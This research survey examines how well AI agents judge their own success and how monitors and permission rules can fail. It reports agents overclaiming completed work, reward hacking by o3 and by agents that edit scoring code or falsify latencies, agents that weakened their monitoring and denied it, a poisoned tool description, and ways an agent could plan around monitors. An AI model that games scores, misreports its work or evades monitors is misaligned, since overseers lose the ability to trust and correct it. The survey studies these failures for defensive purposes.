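Neither arrangement helps much when the agent and whatever checks it rely on the same false information. In one attack on RATION, the attacker changed the description of a billing tool to say that the agent should round amounts up to the next $10. The agent looked up the right customer's bill, got $75.89 and told the user $80. Every tool call was legitimate, and RATION doesn't check the agent's final answer. The agent would probably also have passed its own review, since it had followed what it took to be a billing rule. Restoring the original tool descriptions before each run cut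 the success rate of the best such attack from 15.7% to 1.2%.

A monitor can also make the same mistakes as the agent. In RATION's main tests, the same model acted as the agent and extracted the limits from the user's request. If the model chose the wrong one of two colleagues named Alex to receive a report, the monitor would enforce the wrong address.

Kaptein and colleagues point out that a monitor with fixed rules may miss a slow decline if every step stays below its threshold, and an agent that judges itself one step at a time has the same problem. They assume that agents don't plan around the monitor, an assumption they call reasonable for the agents of March 2026 but fragile. An agent with a long memory and access to its own risk scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low. Hiding the scores from the agent would make this harder, but it could still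 learn from which actions the monitor blocks.

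## An experiment on whether coding agents know when they have failed

An agent's estimates of its own uncertainty help only if they correlate with its results. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues tested this on coding agents in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (February 2026). On average, the agents' estimates of success were 2 to 3.5 times the true success rate, and they were about the same for failed tasks as for successful ones.

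### How the experiment worked

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects. The average task requires changing 107 lines across about four files, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automated tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks.

A second agent, running on the same model, then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but couldn't see the test results. It made its estimates at different points:

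- **Before the work:** it had only the task description and the existing code.
- **During the work:** it also had a record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the working agent's steps.
- **After the work:** it had the finished patch, meaning the proposed change to the code.
- **After the work, looking for bugs:** it had the same patch, but its prompt told it to search for flaws before giving a number.

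Both agents ran on the same model, so a bad estimate can't be due to the judge being a weaker model. The estimates are close to self-reports, but they don't reflect any bias that comes from reviewing work in the same conversation that produced it.

### Calibration and discrimination

Estimates are calibrated if the stated chance of success matches how often success happens. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) defines this for a whole run as

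Pr(Y = 1 | R = r) = r,

where Y is 1 if the run succeeds and R is the estimate. Of all the runs with an estimate of 70%, 70% should succeed. For estimates made during the work, this has to hold at each checkpoint separately. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which sorts estimates into groups of similar size and averages the gap between estimate and success rate across the groups. Zero is perfect.

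Discrimination is whether successful runs get higher estimates than failed ones. Researchers measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) writes as

AUROC = (1 / (|P| · |N|)) · Σ a(i, j), summed over every success i in P and every failure j in N.

Here a(i, j) is 1 if the success has the higher estimate, ½ if the two are equal, and 0 otherwise. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

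An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. If it succeeds on 35% of tasks and estimates a 35% chance of success every time, it is perfectly calibrated but has an AUROC of 0.5. If the same agent estimates 99% for every success and 98% for every failure, its AUROC is 1, but its estimates are far too high to use as probabilities. A rule that demotes an agent when its average estimate gets too low depends on calibration. Escalation depends more on discrimination, because it requires identifying which individual tasks will fail.

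### Estimates before and after the work

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Average estimate when looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
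| AUROC when looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

Kaddour and colleagues call this pattern "agentic overconfidence". Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks put the chance of success at 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks put it below 30%.

Claude's 27 successes and 73 failures form 1,971 pairs of one success and one failure. An AUROC of 0.55 means that the success ranks above the failure in about 1,084 of these pairs, compared with about 986 by chance.

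Estimates made before the work separated successes from failures slightly better than those made afterwards, even though the estimating agent had less information. The differences aren't statistically significant, but they are in the same direction for all three models. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws attention away from how hard the task is. For a task to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser, the estimate before the work was 45%, because the agent would have to get the exact name of a setting right without a reference to check it against. The estimate rose to 82% once there was a tidy patch to look at, but the patch failed.

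Using another company's model as the judge didn't fix the overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. All four averages were too high. A vote among the models wouldn't have worked either. Before starting work, all three models predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right.

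### Doubt during the work

Estimates fell as the work went on. Between the 25% and 75% checkpoints, GPT's average fell from 67% to 47%, Gemini's from 87% to 67%, and Claude's from 58% to 17%, which is below Claude's true success rate.

The estimates fell on successful and failed runs alike, and the averages for the two groups stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's estimates fell more on successful runs (46 points) than on failed ones (38 points). An agent that stopped or asked for help whenever its doubt grew would therefore be about as likely to interrupt a successful run as a failing one. Gemini was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but its average estimate was still three times its true success rate.

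### What looking for bugs improved

Prompting the agents to look for bugs lowered their average estimate by 12 to 15 points. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, a patch that failed had added a missing identifier to a library catalogue's list of fields. In the ordinary review, the agent gave the patch an 85% chance of success. When prompted to look for bugs, the agent found that a later function would still leave the identifier out of the results, and lowered the estimate to 25%.

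However, anything that lowers the estimates will improve the calibration of an agent that fails most of the time. A better test is whether estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones. GPT's estimates fell by 12 points for bad patches and 11 for good ones, so the prompt made it more pessimistic without making it any better at recognising bad patches. Gemini's fell by 18 and 5 points, and Claude's by 16 and 8. That looks like a real improvement, though neither difference was statistically significant. The longer review also cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

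### How far the results can be trusted

Sampling error is far too small to explain the overconfidence. With 100 tasks, a success rate of 35% has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and GPT's average estimate was 38 points too high.

The AUROC figures are much less certain, since Gemini succeeded only 22 times. The 95% interval for GPT's estimates after the work runs from 0.46 to 0.70, and Claude's from 0.42 to 0.67. These models may therefore have had little or no ability to recognise their failures, or a modest ability, but probably not a strong one. All the tasks were coding tasks that the models usually failed, and easier tasks leave less room for overconfidence. The models date from around the end of 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

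### A permission rule based on these estimates

Suppose an operator restricts an agent's permissions when the agent's estimate of its own accuracy, averaged over the last 50 tasks, falls below 70%. GPT estimates 73% after doing the work, so it keeps its permissions even though it succeeds on 35% of tasks. Gemini also keeps its permissions, with a success rate of 22%. Claude estimates 61% and loses its permissions, even though it succeeds more often than Gemini.

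The outcome also depends on when the operator asks. GPT's averages were all below 70% during the work and when it was looking for bugs, so the same agent doing the same work would lose its permissions under either of those procedures but keep them under the standard review. A longer window wouldn't help, because averaging out random variation would only make the estimate settle more firmly at 73%.

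Could the operator just set a higher threshold? That would catch these three agents, but it wouldn't make the rule much better at detecting a decline. If a is the agent's true accuracy, s₁ its average estimate on successes and s₀ its average estimate on failures, then its overall average is

m = a · s₁ + (1 − a) · s₀.

When accuracy falls, the average estimate m falls by only (s₁ − s₀) times as much. Kaddour and colleagues found that s₁ and s₀ differed by at most 5 points in estimates made during the work. With a 5-point difference, a drop in accuracy from 80% to 40% would lower the average estimate by only 2 points. The override rate also changes little as accuracy falls if reviewers reject good and bad work about equally often.

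### Correcting the estimates with past results

If an operator has past runs with known outcomes, a standard correction called Platt scaling can convert the raw estimates into better ones. It fits two numbers, A and B, in

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(A·s + B)),

where s is the raw estimate and p the corrected one. For GPT, this reduced the expected calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug-hunting prompt. But as long as A is positive, the curve only rises, so a run with a higher raw estimate than another also has a higher corrected one. The order stays the same, and so does the AUROC. When the raw estimates carry almost no information, the fitted curve is nearly flat and turns every estimate into something close to 35%.

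With this correction, the 70% rule would rightly demote GPT. But to fit the curve, the operator needed checked outcomes, which already showed that the agent succeeds 35% of the time.

GPT's estimates were less accurate than a constant guess, as measured by the Brier score (the average squared difference between an estimate and the outcome, 1 or 0, so lower is better). Guessing 35% for every GPT task would score 0.23, while GPT's own estimates scored between 0.31 and 0.41, depending on the method. Later work found similar results even after correcting the estimates. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), corrected confidence on customer-service tasks barely beat a constant guess at the average success rate. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that corrected estimates on one coding benchmark generally had almost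 no advantage over such a guess, and reduced the squared error by 1% or 2% at best.

A correction is most useful when checked outcomes arrive late or cover only a few tasks, and the operator needs a reasonable estimate in the meantime. But it then depends on the agent, tasks and working conditions staying much the same. If the operator fits the correction when the agent succeeds 80% of the time, and an update cuts that to 40% but barely changes the raw estimates, the corrected estimate will stay near 80% and the rule will miss the decline it was meant to catch.

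### When the websites change

In *StressWeb* (April 2026), Bai, Wang and colleagues tested how accurate agents' claims remain when conditions change. They built ten websites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and gave eight models 149 tasks on them. Each model attempted every task on the normal site and on six disturbed versions. Some versions scrambled the layout or added junk to the page's code. Others made 35% of actions fail at random, opened pop-ups, or made certain buttons require a double click, with or without a notice saying so.

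The agents passed about 54% of the intermediate checks on the normal sites, and 26% when buttons needed an unannounced double click. Computer science students completed every task in every condition, usually in under ten steps. The agents claimed more successes than they achieved even on the normal sites, and the gap grew with the disturbances. It was widest on the double-click versions, where they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved, so at most 19% of those claims can be true.

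Bai and colleagues didn't test a fitted correction, but their result suggests that one would become inaccurate. If an operator had found that 70% of an agent's claims were true on the normal site and kept using that figure, they would now overstate the reliability of those claims almost fourfold.

The agents' behaviour was a much clearer warning than their claims. On the unannounced double-click version of the site, they repeated the same action three times as often as on the normal one, and once repeated it 92 times in a row. A monitor outside the agent could count those repeats without asking the agent anything.

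Corrections sometimes still work after conditions change. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studied a separate program that predicts success from an agent's steps, using coding agents the program had not been trained on. The predictor did not break down generally across the ten models, but it was persistently about 14 points too confident when it forecast success for GPT-5-mini, and about 11 points too confident when it forecast failure for Claude Opus 4.6. An operator who changes models may therefore be able to keep the old correction, but has to check some new outcomes to know.

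### Data-science agents

Tests can show whether a coding agent succeeded. Data analysis often has no equivalent check, so *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, April 2026) examined whether an agent's conclusion would hold up if the analysis were repeated. An agent running on GPT-5.2-Codex answered a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets on a scale from 0 (strong no) to 100 (strong yes). It did this 100 times per dataset, with small changes that shouldn't affect the answer, such as added irrelevant columns. It did another 100 runs on data whose columns the researchers had shuffled to destroy any real relationship.

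For 6 of the 11 datasets, the runs taken together didn't support a "yes", but a single run could still produce one. In five of those six, the average answer was "no", so the agent was mostly right, and the danger was relying on one run.

A supervising agent then read each answer and its code, and estimated how many of 100 repeats would give a more positive answer. The correlation between these estimates and the actual share was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, so the estimates were less informative where a false finding was more likely. Most estimates were between 30 and 70. This agent wasn't overconfident in the way the coding agents were, but its cautious estimates were almost as uninformative. If a permission rule set a threshold of 70%, the estimates would seldom exceed it, whatever the quality of the analysis.

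### Newer models

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) had models estimate their chance of success on command-line tasks before starting. GLM-5.2, a strong model with downloadable weights, was 13 points too optimistic on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one. Two small models were 22 to 41 points too optimistic. GLM-5.2's gaps look much better than those from early 2026, but it succeeded on 73% and 62% of the tasks, so it had less room to overestimate. Its gaps were 48% and 40% of the largest possible overestimate, compared with 54% for GPT-5.2-Codex and 51% for Claude Opus 4.5 when those models estimated before starting. On the harder benchmark, GLM-5.2 would also have passed the 70% rule, with an estimate of about 77% and a true rate of 62%.

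Other recent tests used agents' final reports instead of percentages. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files. The models included Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for one version of GPT-5.6. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more honest about unread files.

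Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the five scenarios to make thorough review difficult, so the rates are probably higher than they would be in routine work. Their method is still useful for monitoring, because the log of tool calls shows which files an agent opened, whatever the agent reports.

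Coding agents also treat an intermediate result as the finished job. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had uploaded the work to the wrong branch, so the request it was supposed to update hadn't changed. A monitor that relied on the test results would also have missed the error.

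*RUIBench* (November 2026) had coding agents operate robots. When the agents failed a task, Claude Code still claimed to have completed it 82.1% of the time and Codex 70.9%, often when the failure was visible in the camera images. In a separate comparison, telling the agent which of its actions had failed reduced these false claims only from 87.5% to 81.2% of failures. The test has only 30 tasks, but it suggests that feedback on each step does not replace checking the final result.

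### Methods that improve self-assessment

Some researchers read the model's internal activity instead of relying on the agent's stated confidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict success from the internal states of three small coding models, recorded at the end of each action. An operator needs access to the model's internals to use such a classifier, which rules it out for most commercial models.

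Training can make a model better at checking work. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) trained a model to check patches, and using it in place of the untrained checker raised the share of problems solved from 31.9% to 36.5%. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) warns that measurements of whether training has taught an agent to foresee its failures can mislead. Failed runs often differ in length from successful ones, so when researchers pool estimates from the whole run, a predictor that uses only the step number can match a real one.

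Another approach fits a statistical model to records of past runs. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* uses features of the agent's whole run, and *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (2026) applies the approach to gate individual actions. If the predicted chance that the next action will succeed is below a threshold, the gate blocks it and the agent has to plan again. The agent's tier doesn't change.

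*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined nearly 10,000 customer-service runs and found that agents falsely claimed success in 45% of their failures on airline tasks and 48% on retail tasks. The figure was 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. Language models asked to spot the false claims never exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, partly because they took confident wording as evidence of success. A simple classifier based on word patterns reached 0.85 on new tasks of the kind it was trained on. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse, its AUROC fell to about 0.70. With 50 to 100 checked examples each of true and false claims from the new setting, it rose to between 0.79 and 0.83.

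## An experiment on models reviewing their own actions

Kaddour and colleagues had a separate agent judge each finished patch. Many coding tools instead ask the model that wrote the patch to judge it in the same conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that models often rated an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own than when the same action appeared in a new conversation.

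Khullar and colleagues call this shift self-attribution bias. It differs from a model's preference for its own style. A model that ranks its own essays above another model's may be favouring familiar wording, or its essays may be better. In this experiment, the action stays the same and only its place in the conversation changes, so neither style nor quality can explain a different rating.

### How the experiment worked

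Khullar and colleagues asked for ratings in three ways:

- **Fresh context:** a new conversation opens with a user's message that contains the action and asks for a rating.
- **Next turn:** the action appears in the model's previous reply, and the user asks for a rating as a follow-up.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

The researchers also varied who had produced the action. Sometimes the model rated its own work, and sometimes they inserted work from another source into the conversation as if the model had written it.

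They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, most of them released in 2025, on four coding and tool-use datasets:

| Dataset | The action | The judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | A patch for a real software issue, chosen from issues that a weaker model had failed to fix | How correct the patch is; the project's own tests supply the ground truth |
| Code risk | A patch that followed a planted comment asking for something insecure, such as an unsafe shell command | How risky the patch is, and whether to approve it |
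| Computer use | A step in one of 200 prewritten scenarios, half of them with phishing or scam emails | How risky the step is |
| Company email | Forwarding confidential documents to an outsider | How risky the disclosure is |

### How much the ratings changed

On code correctness, Khullar and colleagues report these AUROC values, where 1 means that every correct patch gets a higher rating than every incorrect one:

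| Where the patch appears | The monitor's own patches | Another system's patches |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | 0.99 | not given |
| Next turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The monitor ranked an incorrect patch above a correct one in about 1 pair in 100 when it reviewed them in a fresh context, and in 11 in 100 when it reviewed each patch in the same turn that produced it. This bias raised ratings more for incorrect patches, which a monitor most needs to catch, than for correct ones.

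The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, but a figure caption describes GPT-5 rating its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rating GPT-5's code. If the caption is right, the last column comes from a different monitor. The drop from 0.99 to 0.89 on a model's own patches doesn't depend on that column.

In one code-risk setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the patch appeared as its own work. In the email scenarios, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Such reversals were rare, but 5 to 10 times as common as reversals in the other direction.

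Every model showed the effect on some tasks but not on all of them. Seven of the ten rated essays they hadn't written more harshly, on average, when the essays appeared as their own, but ratings did become more lenient on the prewritten computer-use scenarios. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, found that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20% less risky after the researchers had forced them to click it.

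All these tests are simple, and most cover a single action. Khullar and colleagues didn't study long agent sessions, in which software may compress the earlier conversation, so the size of the bias in real deployments is unknown.

### Labels and extra reasoning

Telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings. Average ratings with "you wrote this", "another model wrote this" and no label were typically within half a point of one another on the ten-point scale. Having the model's own earlier output in the conversation affected the ratings much more.

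*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did find an effect of labels. Ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, rated sets of story ingredients from 1 to 7. Sets labelled as the model's own averaged about 4.9 and those labelled as another model's about 4.5, regardless of who had chosen them. The two studies disagree less than they seem to, since a gap of 0.4 is 7% of this scale and half a point is 5% of Khullar and colleagues' scale. Story ingredients also have no right answer, so a label can probably affect their rating more.

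Anthropic tests for this kind of bias because it uses Claude models to grade one another. In its test of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic labelled each transcript as the work of either Claude or another company's model, although a smaller Claude model had produced all of them. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism in such tests, while Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured "Claude" transcripts by less than 0.2 points out of 10. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a clear bias of 0.1 points. These small biases are reassuring about the effect of labels, but they don't show how the same models rate their own actions in a follow-up question.

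More reasoning didn't reliably reduce the bias either. Khullar and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 different reasoning budgets in the code-risk test and found no consistent change.

In the coding tests, the shift mostly disappeared when another model's patch sat in the same place in the conversation, so the action's position alone probably doesn't explain it. Something about the model's own output matters, but the experiment doesn't show what.

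### Testing a monitor on fixed examples

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of actions, because they can label the set once and reuse it for every version. But another model or a person usually wrote those actions, and the bias is often weak on actions the monitor didn't produce. In the code-correctness test, the follow-up format had an AUROC of 0.99 on another system's patches. A developer who saw only that figure would have no reason to use a fresh context.

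A simple model shows what happens to a threshold set from such a test. Suppose the ratings of good and bad patches follow bell curves of equal width, whose averages are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.99 corresponds to a d of 3.29, and 0.89 to a d of 1.73. Suppose also that the bias raises only the ratings of bad patches, and that the developer picks a pass mark that lets through 5% of bad patches in the test:

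| Situation | Bad patches approved | Good patches approved |
|---|---|---|
| Test on another system's patches | 5% | 95% |
| Own patches, next turn, same pass mark | 37% | 95% |
| Own patches, same turn, same pass mark | 46% | 95% |
| Own patches, same turn, stricter pass mark | 5% | 54% |

A stricter pass mark brings approvals of bad patches back to 5%, but then the monitor rejects nearly half of the good ones.

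The same error would carry over into a permission rule. If a fifth of an agent's patches are bad, the monitor's test results imply that it should reject 23% of all patches, but in same-turn use it rejects only 15%. A rule that demotes the agent at a 20% rejection rate would then trip only by chance. A developer can find this out in advance only by testing the monitor on its own fresh output, in the format that the product will use.

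### A fresh context for every review

Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action and its record into a new context before asking for a rating. In the discussion of their LessWrong post, *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves*, they report little sign that models favoured their own patches in a new context. A reader who trains models to confess in a follow-up message in the same conversation concluded that models do go easier on themselves in that format. The follow-up takes less compute, because the model can reuse its stored processing of the conversation.

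A fresh context removes this bias, but it doesn't make a model a good reviewer. The fresh-context AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.58 that Kaddour and colleagues measured when separate agents judged finished patches on a different benchmark. The reader who trains models to confess also doubted that the code ratings were very informative, since almost all the other models seemed to score GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. The drop between formats is therefore better evidence than the 0.99.

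Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested fresh sessions on finding errors instead of giving ratings. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 pieces of code, tutorials and scripts containing 150 planted errors. The score was F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real:

| Review by the same model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Fresh session, with only the finished work | 28.6% |
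| Once, in the session that produced the work | 27.1% |
| A second time, in that session | 21.7% |

The fresh session was clearly better than a repeated review, but its lead over a single review could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26). Song first reported a significant lead, then dropped one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files.

Song planted the errors, so the model was not looking for its own mistakes, and the bias is weakest on other authors' work. Song's result is therefore not a failed replication of Khullar and colleagues' result. Song also cites an experiment by Tsui in which models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors that came from outside.

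The usefulness of a fresh context also depends on who writes what the reviewer reads. If the agent writes the summary, it can leave out the risky step or describe it as harmless. The operator's software can avoid this by copying the action and the tool log directly into the reviewer's context.

### What remains when the reviewer is the same model

A model has the same gaps in its knowledge when it starts a new session. If it wrongly treats a date function as including the last day, it will probably write the bug and then approve it, however many new sessions review the code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that this happens even between different models, because a model acting as a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same one. The judges therefore overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, in some cases especially those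 from the same provider.

Models may also favour their own output even when they don't know who wrote it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), where authorship was hidden, every model ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Models favoured answers from their own family by about as much. Chae and colleagues found no such preference in blind ratings after controlling for the quality of each selection and the severity of each judge. But their models only picked items from a list, so the judges had no writing style to favour, as they would with an agent's code and reports.

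Self-review can also be too harsh. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solve 100 olympiad maths problems, then compared two reviewers of the same answers:

| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | All answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 85% | 35% | 59% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 56% | 2% | 28% |

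The solver's true error rate was 48%, so the same model made the solver look worse than it was and the other model made it look better. The two reviewers would be about equally sensitive as triggers for demotion, because a 10-point rise in the solver's error rate would raise either reviewer's rejection rate by about 5 points. The other model might have caught more errors than the table shows, since 16% of its reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances.

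### Reviewers from another family

A reviewer from a different developer avoids self-attribution bias and at least some shared mistakes, but it also has to be good enough. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 write and review solutions to 116 programming problems. The reviewer couldn't run the code and had to submit a final version. The table gives the share of solutions that passed hidden tests:

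| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Claude | Reviewed by Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| Codex | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

When Codex reviewed Claude's work, it fixed 3 failing solutions and broke 13 working ones. Codex's drafts improved even when Codex itself reviewed them. On these tasks, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was reviewing its own work.

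Using two different models as reviewers may find more errors than using either alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a follow-up on the same planted errors, found that a fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 did about equally well singly but caught partly different errors. Together, one review from each found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. The pair's lead over two GPT-5.4 reviews wasn't significant, so part of the gain over two Claude reviews may come from GPT-5.4 being a strong reviewer.

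The choice of outside reviewer also depends on the failure the operator wants to catch. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) exposed judges to misleading cues, such as false appeals to authority or majority opinion. A second judge from the same model family corrected only a fraction of the resulting errors, and which judge from another family did best depended on the kind of cue.

The advantage of an outside reviewer may also shrink over time. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends measuring each combination of model and judge against known correct answers. An operator would have to repeat that measurement after replacing either one.

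## Test runs in which agents altered their own scores

In some tests, agents changed their own scores, whereas an overconfident agent or a lenient reviewer may only be mistaken. Changing the scores is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how it is computed instead of doing the task.

### OpenAI's o3 in METR's tests

METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, published an early collection of such cases in June 2025. For METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, its staff examined runs of o3, then a leading OpenAI model, on a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench. They counted reward hacking in 39 of 128 runs, all of them on three tasks:

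| Task | What o3 tried to falsify | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up a model-training script | Running time | 21 of 21 |
| Write a fast program for a graphics chip | Running time or the answer itself | 6 of 24 |
| Build a system that solves programming-contest problems | Accuracy | 12 of 28 |

The counts include failed attempts, so o3 didn't get a false score every time. They also include runs of the contest task in which o3 looked for an answer key that didn't exist. The figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

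METR found reward hacking in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%) on HCAST, a broader set of tasks. The rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the whole scoring function on those tasks, which may also have been harder. METR also searched the HCAST runs less thoroughly. Its staff read every run of the three RE-Bench tasks but relied on another model to flag suspicious HCAST runs.

After o3 had produced one plan to falsify a running time, METR asked it whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did fit the user's intention.

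Instructions not to cheat made little difference. On the training-script task, o3 began with a plan to reward hack in 16 of 20 runs with the original prompt, 16 of 20 when the prompt asked it not to cheat, and 14 of 20 when the prompt asked it not to reward hack. A difference of two runs could easily be due to chance. MIRI, a US research institute, reports in its overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) that newer models still sometimes ignore such instructions, even while referring to them in their reasoning.

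A high score in these tests brought o3 no reward. METR thinks the model learned to cheat during training, where high scores did bring rewards, and then did the same on similar tasks.

### Write access to the metric

METR's scoring code ran where o3 could access it. A self-restricting agent could have the same access to the code that measures its performance. If the agent can change that code or the result, the metric isn't reliable just because someone else wrote it, even if an outside gateway enforces the agent's permissions.

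A monitor that trips at 10 errors in a window of 50 actions catches an agent with a 30% error rate in 96% of windows. If the agent makes half of its errors look like successes, its recorded error rate falls to 15%, and the monitor trips in only 21% of windows.

In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) had agents running on two small open models improve machine-learning programs for credit risk, image recognition and sentiment analysis. When the agents could edit the scoring code, they tampered with the score in half of the runs. No tampering succeeded when the researchers computed the score with a clean copy of that code outside the agents' workspace. This protection added 25% to 31% to the median running time.

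The 50% figure is a poor guide to how often a capable agent would tamper. It was the same for both models, and the experiment used two types of agent in equal numbers, so one type may have tampered every time and the other never. Models this small may also edit a scoring file out of confusion. The clean copy helps regardless of why they edited the file.

Protecting the scoring code doesn't protect the test data. Atinafu and Cohen also ran scripted attacks, which could still read the test answers during training when only the code was locked. The score was then computed correctly but no longer measured what the program had learned. Blocking both changes to the scoring code and access to the test answers stopped every scripted attack. A permission system would also have to keep an agent from reading the expected answers to its seeded checks.

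An agent can also falsify a number after measuring it correctly. *Misalignment Bounty* (2025), a project that collected examples of agent misbehaviour from the public, describes an agent that compared three algorithms. One took 0.7 seconds, but the agent reported 5.21 seconds because an automatic checker awarded more points for a larger gap between the algorithms' times. The report scored 100 out of 100. The user had demanded a score of at least 90, and the project was looking for misbehaviour, so the case can't be used to estimate how common this is. But because such falsification is possible, a latency metric should go straight from the external clock to a record that the agent can't edit.

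The monitor also needs protection. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal agents had weakened parts of a system that monitored them and that one later wrongly denied doing so, according to Reuters' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

### Improving a metric without editing it

An agent may not need write access to its score if it can influence which cases count toward it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested frontier models in eight settings where an unintended action could earn a high score. Every model took such actions in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

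Three of the settings are close to the problem of an agent that manages its own record:

- **Sales:** the agent enters sales in the spreadsheet that tracks its quota. It is $45,000 short on the last day of the quarter, and the only valid sale is worth about $30,000. It can reach the quota only by recording an invalid one, such as a colleague's sale or one the customer hasn't confirmed.
- **Customer service:** the agent has to give every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers measured whether it left out the link more often for hostile customers than for friendly ones.
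- **Email:** the agent decides which messages its user should read. The researchers measured whether it hid a suggestion to replace the email assistant more often than a suggestion to replace a different assistant.

The customer-service agent can't change the ratings, but it could improve its score by choosing which customers get the rating link. Suppose 20 of its 100 customers would rate it badly, and everyone who gets the link uses it. If all 100 get the link, 20% of the ratings are bad. If the agent doesn't send it to 15 of the 20 unhappy customers, 5 of 85 ratings are bad, or about 6%. An agent that chooses which outputs go to a reviewer could lower its override rate in the same way.

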